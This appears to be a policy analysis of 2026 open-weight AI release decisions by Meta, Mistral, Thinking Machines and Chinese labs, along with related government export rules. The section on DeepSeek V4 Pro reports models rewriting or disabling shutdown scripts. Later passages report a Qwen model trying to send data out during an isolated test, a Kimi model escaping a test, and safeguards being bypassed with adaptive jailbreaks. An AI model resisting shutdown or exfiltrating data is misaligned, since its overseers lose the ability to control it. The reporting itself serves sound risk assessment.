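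Spark Open is also easier to run than its size suggests. At one byte per weight, its 816 billion weights take up about 816 gigabytes, and two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold them. An attacker who owned two of these computers would not have to rent computing power.

### Safety or business?

If Meta kept models closed because they were dangerous, those models should have done badly in safety tests, and Meta should have released them once it had dealt with the problem. If it kept them closed for business reasons, it should always have withheld its best model, whatever the tests found, and released older models once a better product had replaced them.

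The timing of Meta's releases fits the business explanation. On 12 October Meta launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* reports that Meta presented them as rivals to the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later Meta released the open model Spark Open, which by then was two steps behind its best. The step between them was Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Meta would not say at that model's September launch whether it would open the weights.

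The evidence about Meta's intentions also favors the business explanation. Before Spark was released, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Meta planned to open some versions later, after checking that they added no new level of risk, but that Wang had indicated some of the largest models would stay proprietary. Axios read this as a hedge that would attract developers while protecting the advantage Meta got from its biggest models. Wang told Bloomberg in October that Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Only the security reason concerns danger. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta did not sell access to models no longer applied by July 2026, when the company began selling access to Spark, as Oman Observer reported in *Meta unveils an open version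 of its most powerful AI model*.

Commercial reasons can also explain the return to openness. Chinese open models had become popular with American companies that wanted to cut their AI bills. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that Meta had noticed how much these companies were paying to run AI and how much they wanted control over their models. The licence for Spark Open still protects Meta's revenue. According to Lambert, a company with sales above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to build products on Spark Open.

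Commercial motives explain the first three months less well. Meta wasn't selling access to Spark in April, and the model was behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in that position has the most to gain from giving its model away, as the Chinese start-ups had found. Meta may have wanted to keep its new methods from competitors, but the biological finding explains the delay at least as well.

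Safety concerns probably explain why Meta took until October to publish anything of Spark's size, and business reasons probably explain why its best model stays closed. Had the tests found nothing, Meta might well have opened a version of Spark in the spring, but it is hard to believe that it would have opened Wonder. The forecast was that releases would stop at dangerous capability levels. In this case the dangerous result delayed release by about six months, after which Meta published the weights of a later version of the same model.

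### Inkling and the two questions

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. The lab explained its reasoning on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It argued that a developer should ask whether the model is safe, which means finding out what harmful tasks it can do, how accessible it is and what happens when somebody removes its guardrails. The lab also wanted developers to ask whether the ecosystem is ready, meaning whether organisations can patch their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI to strengthen their defences.

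The answer to the second question can change even if the model does not. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in common software. Publishing it would be reckless while most organisations take months to install patches, but might be acceptable once they take days. Thinking Machines accepts this and says that a model it holds back today could become safe enough to open later.

The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that anyone given access for this purpose might misuse it. Its answer is to widen access in steps, through a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning and vetted defenders, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. The steps also have to be quick, since lessons from an old model soon stop being useful.

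For Inkling, the company tested the models itself, commissioned tests from four outside organisations and ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and vulnerable users. On the company's own tests, Inkling and Inkling-Small did about as well as other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those other models already posed.

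This is a fairly careful marginal-risk argument. Thinking Machines recognised that a model no more capable than its rivals can still make harm easier, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might do so. But the argument has the usual weakness of depending on which models are already available. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, and many releases would look acceptable when compared with a model that strong.

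It also meant that Inkling's release did not test the second question, whether the world's defences are ready, because readiness hardly matters when a release adds almost nothing. Readiness matters for a model that would be the first of its kind, and for that case Thinking Machines offers no measure, such as the share of hospitals that install an urgent patch within a week. Without such a measure, two developers could look at the same defences and disagree about whether they were ready. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in open models, because it sells Tinker, a service for customising them.

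### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral announced its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and offered a preview through its own service. Mistral promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It published them on 29 October, two days later than expected. Hugging Face's *Welcome Le Chonk* (2026), which uses Mistral's nickname for the model, is also dated 29 October.

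Mistral continued training the model for three weeks before releasing it to the public. Its score on a test of coding tasks rose by 13 percentage points to 41%, and its cyber-defence scores also improved (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). What outsiders learned early in the preview therefore applied to a weaker model than the one released, which defeats part of the purpose of releasing in stages.

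Mistral published two cyber results with the weights, including a score of 51% on an index that measures whether a model can find flaws in code, reproduce them and repair them. Mistral presents this as defensive skill, though attackers also need to find and reproduce flaws. Its summary calls the model a leader in defensive security, but two other open-weight models score higher in the company's own chart, at 56% and 57%.

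Mistral Large 4 also refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which Mistral says is the highest rate it has measured for an open model. On the same requests, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. All these figures come from Mistral and describe the models before anyone retrains them. A high refusal rate on standard questions doesn't show that a model's safeguards will hold when someone tries to bypass them. Anthropic's researchers, for example, usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple methods.

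Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, so it adjusted the safeguards. It gives a specialised version to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral argues for publishing the weights anyway because companies and governments that hold them can own, adapt and control their AI without relying on a foreign supplier. Mistral keeps some control by requiring a commercial licence from anyone who wants to sell the model as a service.

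Meta judged Spark Open against its own thresholds, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models, and Mistral published refusal rates, so a model could pass one company's test and fail another's. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards among open-weight developers, and the autumn's releases suggest that little had changed.

### Reflection, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI

Reflection AI announced its first model, Beam, in the same week as Muse Spark Open. It disclosed more about biology than any other Western developer, reporting exam scores and a planning trial. According to Lambert, the two American releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without them, more than twenty Chinese models would have ranked above the best Western one.

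That count also covers the open models of Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which refused 84% of the malicious requests in Mistral's comparison, has about 1/26 as many weights as Spark Open, and Google has never published the weights of a Gemini model. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models partly because people need chips to run them. Among the three companies, the fullest dangerous-capability results published with an open model are still those OpenAI released for gpt-oss in August 2025. None of the three was publishing its best model, so none has had to decide whether to stop. They can keep releasing small open models indefinitely, and those releases won't count for or against the forecast.

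| Model | Date | Weights published? | Test reported | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Yes | No significant uplift in chemical, biological or hacking trials | Openness helps developers and costs Meta no sales |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Announced April 2025 | No | None | None; the press reported disappointing performance |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | No | High chemical and biological risk not ruled out without safeguards | High-risk findings, particularly in biology |
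| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | Yes | About level with other open models; four outside testers; fine-tuning study | No material risk beyond existing open models |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 10 August 2026 | Yes | Moderate or lower chemical and biological risk | Wide access, and competition with foreign laboratories |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full (Meta) | 12 October 2026 | No | Full report promised | Security and performance |
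| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | Yes | Met Meta's thresholds; full report promised | Everyone should have access to the best models |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Announced October 2026 | Yes | Four biological exams; planning trial with 20 people | No material uplift for novices |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Preview 6 October, weights 29 October 2026 | Yes | Refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests | Users can own and control their AI |

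## Release decisions in China

Most large Western developers already keep their best models closed, so an end to open releases would change little for them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* explains that most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, even though it is hard to make money that way. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese companies' decisions are therefore the main evidence on whether open releases will end once models have dangerous abilities.

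### From R1 to Hy4 Preview

After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. According to Willison (2026), DeepSeek then released V3.2 in December 2025 and previews of V4 Pro and V4 Flash in April 2026. Willison tried most of the large Chinese models as they came out and noted whether he could download them.

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later under a licence that allows almost any use. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that users were soon comparing its ability to carry out tasks on its own with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In CAISI's July tests, however, Opus 4.8 was well ahead at hacking.

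On 8 July Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, who thought China might find models approaching the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". Eight days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, which it did. According to The Wire China, the day after the announcement Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize the opportunity "to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI in the speech.

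DeepSeek updated V4 Flash at the end of July and V4 Pro in mid-August, and published the weights of both. The new V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion weights. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Tencent published Hy4 Preview on 29 August. By then, Chinese developers had published six large models in less than eleven weeks, and one of them, GLM-5.3, was almost as good as Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Witzke had said only that China "may" decide against release, so these releases do not refute him, but neither the companies nor the government decided against it while he was being quoted.

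### What the companies had tested in public

The widely repeated figure that Chinese developers publish safety tests for 3.6% of their models comes from SemiAnalysis and spread through a Reuters report in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For 31 of them, SemiAnalysis found a published safety test result that it could match to the specific model.

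A result could concern harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A general statement that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and another 13 presumably came with statements too vague to qualify. Nine models, or 1.1%, had a result by launch day, and the other 22 results came out later.

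The 3.6% is a poor guide to the most capable models because small, old and experimental models make up much of the total. Arab48, an Arabic news site that describes the method more fully, reports that 116 of the 857 were research models. SemiAnalysis also did not apply the result for one model to its other sizes, so a company that tested its flagship thoroughly and then released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their shares because companies name and count their versions differently. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count can't show how much worse the Chinese companies are.

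It also found that by mid-September no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. The companies may have run such tests privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did. But the forecasters expected a dangerous result to lead to a decision about release, and outsiders could not tell whether a company that published its weights had found no danger, had found danger and published anyway, or had not run the tests.

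Two foreign institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights, and the model did worse than the best American ones. Their assessments of GLM-5.2 appeared in July, weeks after people began downloading it.

### Z.ai's warnings about GLM-5.3

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August. Such warnings give organisations a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers use the model to find them.

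The warnings could cover only the flaws that Z.ai found in the software it examined. Attackers can choose other software or run the model for longer. Attackers also gained an ability that earlier open models had lacked. Willison quotes results on 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test of attacks on compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

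Z.ai also kept a public ledger of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said listed only publicly known flaws. The company later removed the ledger from its website and now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases, according to *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* by Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI. Colville points out that Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, and concludes that even a laboratory that wants to be open depends on the government's permission. Without a public record, outsiders can't easily tell how many organisations acted on Z.ai's warnings before the weights came out.

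### The outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned the fullest public assessment of a Chinese open-weight model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is broader than anything SemiAnalysis had found. It came out on 26 November, more than three months after DeepSeek published the weights, so it could not have affected the decision to release them.

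Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself. It says that DeepSeek did not review the findings and could not veto them, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for a paid evaluation. However, Concordia AI also has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*.

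The evaluators compared V4 Pro with its April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and best closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In the Vapor Panda campaign, likewise, a person directed the DeepSeek agents throughout. V4 Pro outscored human experts on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thought it might lower the knowledge barrier for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

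Despite these abilities, V4 Pro would probably fall into the lowest tier of the policy DeepSeek published a week later, because a stronger open-weight model already exists in each area.

The results on safeguards are less reassuring. When the testers adapted their attempts to get past V4 Pro's refusals, its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. External guardrails, such as filters, recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people who download the model don't get them. Concordia AI also tested the model only through an online service, so, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it did not retrain the weights. A determined user could probably get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

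V4 Pro also rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails, and in 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so Concordia AI advises interpreting the figures with caution. Another Beijing company, Fangcun AI, had found similar behaviour in October in DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash. Ynet reports that the model disabled the shutdown program in 39% of tests when warned that the program was about to run, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's researchers thought that the model's drive to finish its work could outweigh its caution. That seems more plausible than a wish to survive, because a simple instruction would be unlikely to remove such a wish.

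### Reduced models in October and November

Until September, Chinese developers had mostly published their large models as they were. Moonshot then removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive uses. Ding and Anderson report that in early November Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". This is close to what the forecasters had said, but Tencent responded by changing the model and continuing to release open weights.

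Tencent also had outsiders examine Hy4 before it released the weights. Báo Mới names them as Alice, a safety start-up with Israeli and American roots, and Fangcun AI. Fangcun's founder, Xiaojian Li, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but that no method could eliminate the risk. He has a business interest in such work, but acknowledging its limits does little to promote it.

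Ding and Anderson present these changes as following the draft export limits that China's commerce ministry issued on 16 October. The dates make this doubtful for Moonshot. It launched K3.1 Pro a week later, on 23 October, and a company can't remove material from a model's training after the training has finished. Moonshot must have decided before the limits were issued, and so for some other reason, unless officials had told it what was coming. Concern about hacking that summer, including Kimi K3's escape from a test, is at least as good an explanation.

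K3.1 Pro was also the strongest open model yet relative to its closed rivals. According to Willison, it scored 55 on an index of general ability compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. The index doesn't measure danger. Moonshot's reductions would barely affect the score, so Moonshot was promising the public a model within a few points of the best in the world.

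### Z.ai delays GLM-5.4

Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November for subscribers to its coding service and did not publish the weights. It said it would publish them after "completing necessary safety hardening", but gave no date. GLM-5.2 had gone from subscriber access to public release in three days.

Z.ai's delay is the clearest Chinese case of a developer holding back weights for a stated safety reason, and the nearest parallel to Meta's Muse Spark. It is weaker evidence because Z.ai did not say that a test had found anything or that the model had crossed a threshold. A delay also helps the developer commercially, since people who want the model must subscribe in the meantime.

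How much hardening would help depends on what Z.ai means by it. More refusal training would probably not protect anyone for long, because Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Removing some of the model's hacking ability would protect people more, but Z.ai has already trained the model.

### Was Alibaba's closed flagship new?

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, a week before GLM-5.4. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, and people can use it only through Alibaba's own services. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights were open. That is true of the model immediately before it, Qwen 3.8 Max, whose weights Alibaba decided in July 2026 to publish. But Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without weights in September 2025 and kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026.

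The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison cites, suspected that Xi's speech had influenced the July decision, because the two came within days of each other. If he is right, Alibaba was willing to open its best model just after the country's leader praised openness, then returned to its usual practice in November. The July release slightly weakens the inference that Alibaba would have kept Qwen4-Max closed regardless of the circumstances.

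Alibaba does not seem to have said why it kept Qwen4-Max closed. In the press release quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, it promises smaller open models from the same series but does not explain why the largest is closed. Alibaba also launched the model without a technical report or model card, so outsiders can't look there for a test result that might have prompted the decision.

There are some signs of a safety motive. Alibaba removed training data that would improve the model's ability to attack systems, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Three weeks earlier, Stan reports, the Canadian AI company Cohere had said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Alibaba had released that model as a preview of the architecture it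 was using for Qwen4, so the incident involved a model closely related to the new flagship.

But Moonshot and Tencent made similar changes to models that they intended to publish. Qwen4-Max was not clearly stronger than Kimi K3.1, which Moonshot had promised to open. Alibaba's own charts put Qwen4-Max at 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line. The two were almost level on DeepSWE, a coding test. If Moonshot published as planned on 4 November, the weights of Qwen4-Max would have added little to what attackers could already get, so safety alone is a poor explanation for keeping it closed.

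Export law better explains the timing. Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen4-Max were the same size, but between the two the ministry proposed limits that would cover models of more than two trillion weights. It also required companies to register covered exports immediately, including when they license technology abroad. An open licence that lets foreigners download a model might count as an export, though ChinaTalk notes that the definition of exporting a model is unclear. Companies would have reason to be cautious, since they cannot undo a release.

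However, closing the weights would not have exempted Alibaba from the proposed rules. The draft could also restrict overseas deployment of the strongest models, and Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max through Singapore and Virginia. Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights a week after the draft came out. The draft may have made Alibaba more hesitant, but it didn't require Chinese companies to withhold their flagship models.

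The business explanation needs the fewest assumptions. By the end of the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven companies were selling access to it on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. Moonshot tries to limit this through its licence, which requires larger hosting companies to reach a separate agreement. Alibaba runs one of the largest cloud businesses in China and wants the hosting revenue for itself. It also closed its flagships in September 2025 and May 2026, when it had the same motive and there was no export draft. Business reasons therefore probably explain most of the decision, though the export draft may have been a further reason not to repeat July's exception.

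### What Alibaba still publishes

On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for people to run on their own machines. It has 35 billion weights and uses about three billion of them at a time. Qwen4-Max has about 69 times as many weights. A compressed version of Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

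Size is a poor measure of how much Alibaba is holding back. Alibaba reports that its new Qwen4-35B-A3B does better than the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash at several kinds of work, including software engineering and medical reasoning. In August, an independent index had already put Alibaba's open Qwen 3.8 27B one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have about 28 and 63 times as many weights. Models this small are also the easiest for novices to run and retrain. The results that 凤凰网 lists for Qwen4-35B-A3B cover coding, medicine and video, and none is a safety test.

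If the strongest Chinese developers all kept their flagship models closed but continued to release small models like this one, the public would still get near-frontier abilities a few months later. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December depends on a model's abilities, not its size, so it could in principle apply to a small model that was unusually good at hacking.

The table lists each decision with the date the developer published the weights or, if it had not, the date it launched the model. A "full set" means public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

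| Model | Date | Safety testing before release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | No full set | Published |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No full set | Withheld |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | None reported | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 previews | April 2026 | No full set | Published |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | May 2026 | No full set | Withheld |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | No full set; foreign tests followed in July | Published |
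| Qwen 3.8 Max | Decision in July 2026 | No full set | Published |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Hacking tests by AISI and CAISI | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | No full set | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | No full set; Concordia AI's followed in November | Published |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Z.ai's security review, with warnings to affected organisations | Published |
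| Hy4 Preview | 29 August 2026 | No full set | Published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Launched 23 October 2026, weights promised by 4 November | Moonshot's own hacking test | Published with abilities reduced, if Moonshot kept its promise |
| Hy4 | November 2026 | Assessments by Alice and Fangcun AI | Published with abilities reduced |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No technical report or model card | Withheld, with abilities also reduced |
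| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | "Safety hardening" not yet complete | Withheld for the time being |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | None among the main published results | Published |

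## What governments did

A government order is the most direct way to turn developers' separate decisions into a general stop, because it can bind every developer in a country at once. By late 2026, China had authority over most of the companies that publish near-frontier weights, while the United States and the European Union could influence those companies only indirectly. None of the three had banned open releases.

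### American policy before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. President Biden had asked for the advice in a 2023 executive order. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence about what the models could do, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and be ready to act.

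This is close to the sequence the forecasters described, except that a government takes the developer's place. CAISI later collected some of the evidence when it tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it mainly compared them with American models. A government cannot use such a comparison to decide when to act unless someone has also set a limit.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open weights. It presented them as a way to make American technology the world's standard and left developers to decide whether to release their models. It also assigned CAISI to test leading models for national security risks, but did not tie release decisions to the results.

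### An order against a closed model

The most drastic American intervention of 2026 targeted a closed developer, Anthropic. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that on 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

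The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his company's models helped prompt the order. Alexander had expected a frightened government to ban open weights after an attack. In this case, the government acted partly on a developer's warnings, and it could do so because the model was closed. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched the model off. The order was also reversible. Fable was evidently back in service within weeks, since CBS News lists it among the closed models whose guardrails obstructed Hugging Face's investigation.

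The American debate over open weights was about Chinese models. In the summer of 2026, officials considered making it harder for American companies to use them, according to The Decoder. They do not seem to have settled the matter by mid-October, when The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described American sanctions on the Chinese industry as a possibility.

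### The July letter and Amodei's reply

More than 70 companies, by CBS News' count, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI signed too, although The Decoder mentions claims that it was still lobbying against open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published a reply days later.

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Their best argument was that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in that month supports this.

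Amodei agreed that open models help defenders, but argued that this doesn't hold in biology. A sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, he wrote, while building defences would take years even in the best case. Developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes much longer than the days a software company needs to release a patch.

If Amodei is right, a short delay will not help much. Suppose biological defences take three years on average and sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model in six months. In Commey's model of a defender-first window, defenders would then be ready first only about one time in seven, however long the window lasted. Novices would be held back only until another developer published an equivalent model. Amodei's argument therefore supports a lasting restriction that every developer observes, which is much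 harder to achieve than a pause by one company.

The letter's supporters can answer that the danger in biology remains unproven. The best laboratory trial found no clear gain for novices, though it used models from mid-2025. Governments could also strengthen defences that don't depend on controlling models, such as screening DNA orders. This is a reasonable case against acting on today's evidence, but it is weaker against Amodei's point that a published model can't be recalled. The weights might already be public before a trial settled the question.

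The two sides also disagreed about safety research. The companies said open models increase transparency and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite was "at least as likely". There is little evidence for either claim.

Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because the people he worried about were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted the government to require safety tests for all powerful models, whatever their origin or licence. He saw growing agreement on this, with proposals to exempt the weaker models that start-ups and researchers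 use.

A mandatory test that can block a release bans the models that fail it. That may be the right policy, but somebody has to choose the pass mark, and developers have not agreed on one even for closed models. A Chinese developer could also publish an untested model from Beijing. American officials could press Hugging Face, an American company, not to host it, but the developer could post the files on a Chinese site. Amodei's objection to banning Chinese models therefore applies to his own proposal too, because careful businesses would comply and attackers would download the model elsewhere.

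Critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese competitors is evidence against this, because such a ban would have helped Anthropic. Mandatory tests would also help it, though less obviously, because a company that already runs them would have to do little more.

### Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagreed in Tech Policy Press, pointing out that the call for openness came under the first of Xi's four views on AI. Under the second, Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control.

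The phrase about openness also dates back to China's 2017 AI development plan, where it meant sharing technology in general, before there were large language models to release. Xi was pairing development with security even earlier, and a 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on both. Officials can therefore quote the speech to support or oppose a release.

Webster thinks Beijing gains a lot from openness. Developers around the world build on Chinese models, which may improve their view of China and bring customers to its cloud companies. Cheap Chinese models also undercut the American companies that benefit from Washington's chip controls. Beijing would therefore need a strong reason to order a general stop to open releases.

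Chinese policy moved somewhat towards control in the autumn. Ding and Anderson report that in early November China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and one of its officials spoke of building security into the development process. The most specific step was the export draft that the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 16 October.

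### What the October draft would control

China has a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. A draft revision would add 23 AI technologies to it. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence.

The most relevant Chinese export ban covers AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ban applies only if the technology meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would only need a licence, as would the core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models, including their weights, source code and training methods.

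Very few models meet the size thresholds. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the draft's limit. Only four recent Chinese models had more than two trillion weights, among them Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer could avoid the weight limit by building a slightly smaller model, though Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion weights.

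The "world-leading" test is much broader. Read literally, a model would meet it by ranking in the global top ten for any one of overall performance, a specialised ability, how often people use it, training efficiency or safety. The draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking.

According to The Straits Times, the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. On that reading, a developer could publish a model of any size as long as it had kept important data out of the training. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal instead treats training data as a separate ground for control. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise presents two trillion weights as enough by itself to trigger control. The law firm's reading is probably right, since it goes through the draft's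 categories one at a time.

The controls also serve purposes other than preventing danger. In ChinaTalk's view, the limits on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, while those on attack tools mainly protect the state. Beijing has also used the catalogue as leverage. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. If the ministry refused a licence for a large open model, the cause could be a trade dispute, so the refusal would not confirm the forecast.

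### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports how a spokesperson applied this to different ways of selling or sharing a model:

| How a covered model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer had already published the weights | No control |
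| The developer publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| A foreign customer receives the weights to run itself | Licence required |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Users reach the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | No control |

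Publishing the weights of a model that meets the thresholds would count as an export, but the ministry says it would approve open releases almost as soon as a company files the paperwork. This gives officials a list of releases and a procedure they could tighten later, while leaving companies free to publish for now. The draft also gives Alibaba little justification for withholding Qwen4-Max, since an open release would have qualified for the automatic licence.

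The automatic licence can apply only to restricted technologies, because Chinese law forbids the export of prohibited ones. Whether it can cover a general model that is good at hacking therefore depends on how officials classify the model. GLM-5.3 can find flaws, which is a restricted ability, but it can also build working exploits, which starts to resemble a prohibited one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a system's design and main purpose may affect its classification. If so, the ban would cover dedicated attack tools but not GLM-5.3. If officials looked only at what a model can do, the ban could stop the release of a strong open model because of its dangerous abilities, which is close to what the forecasters expected.

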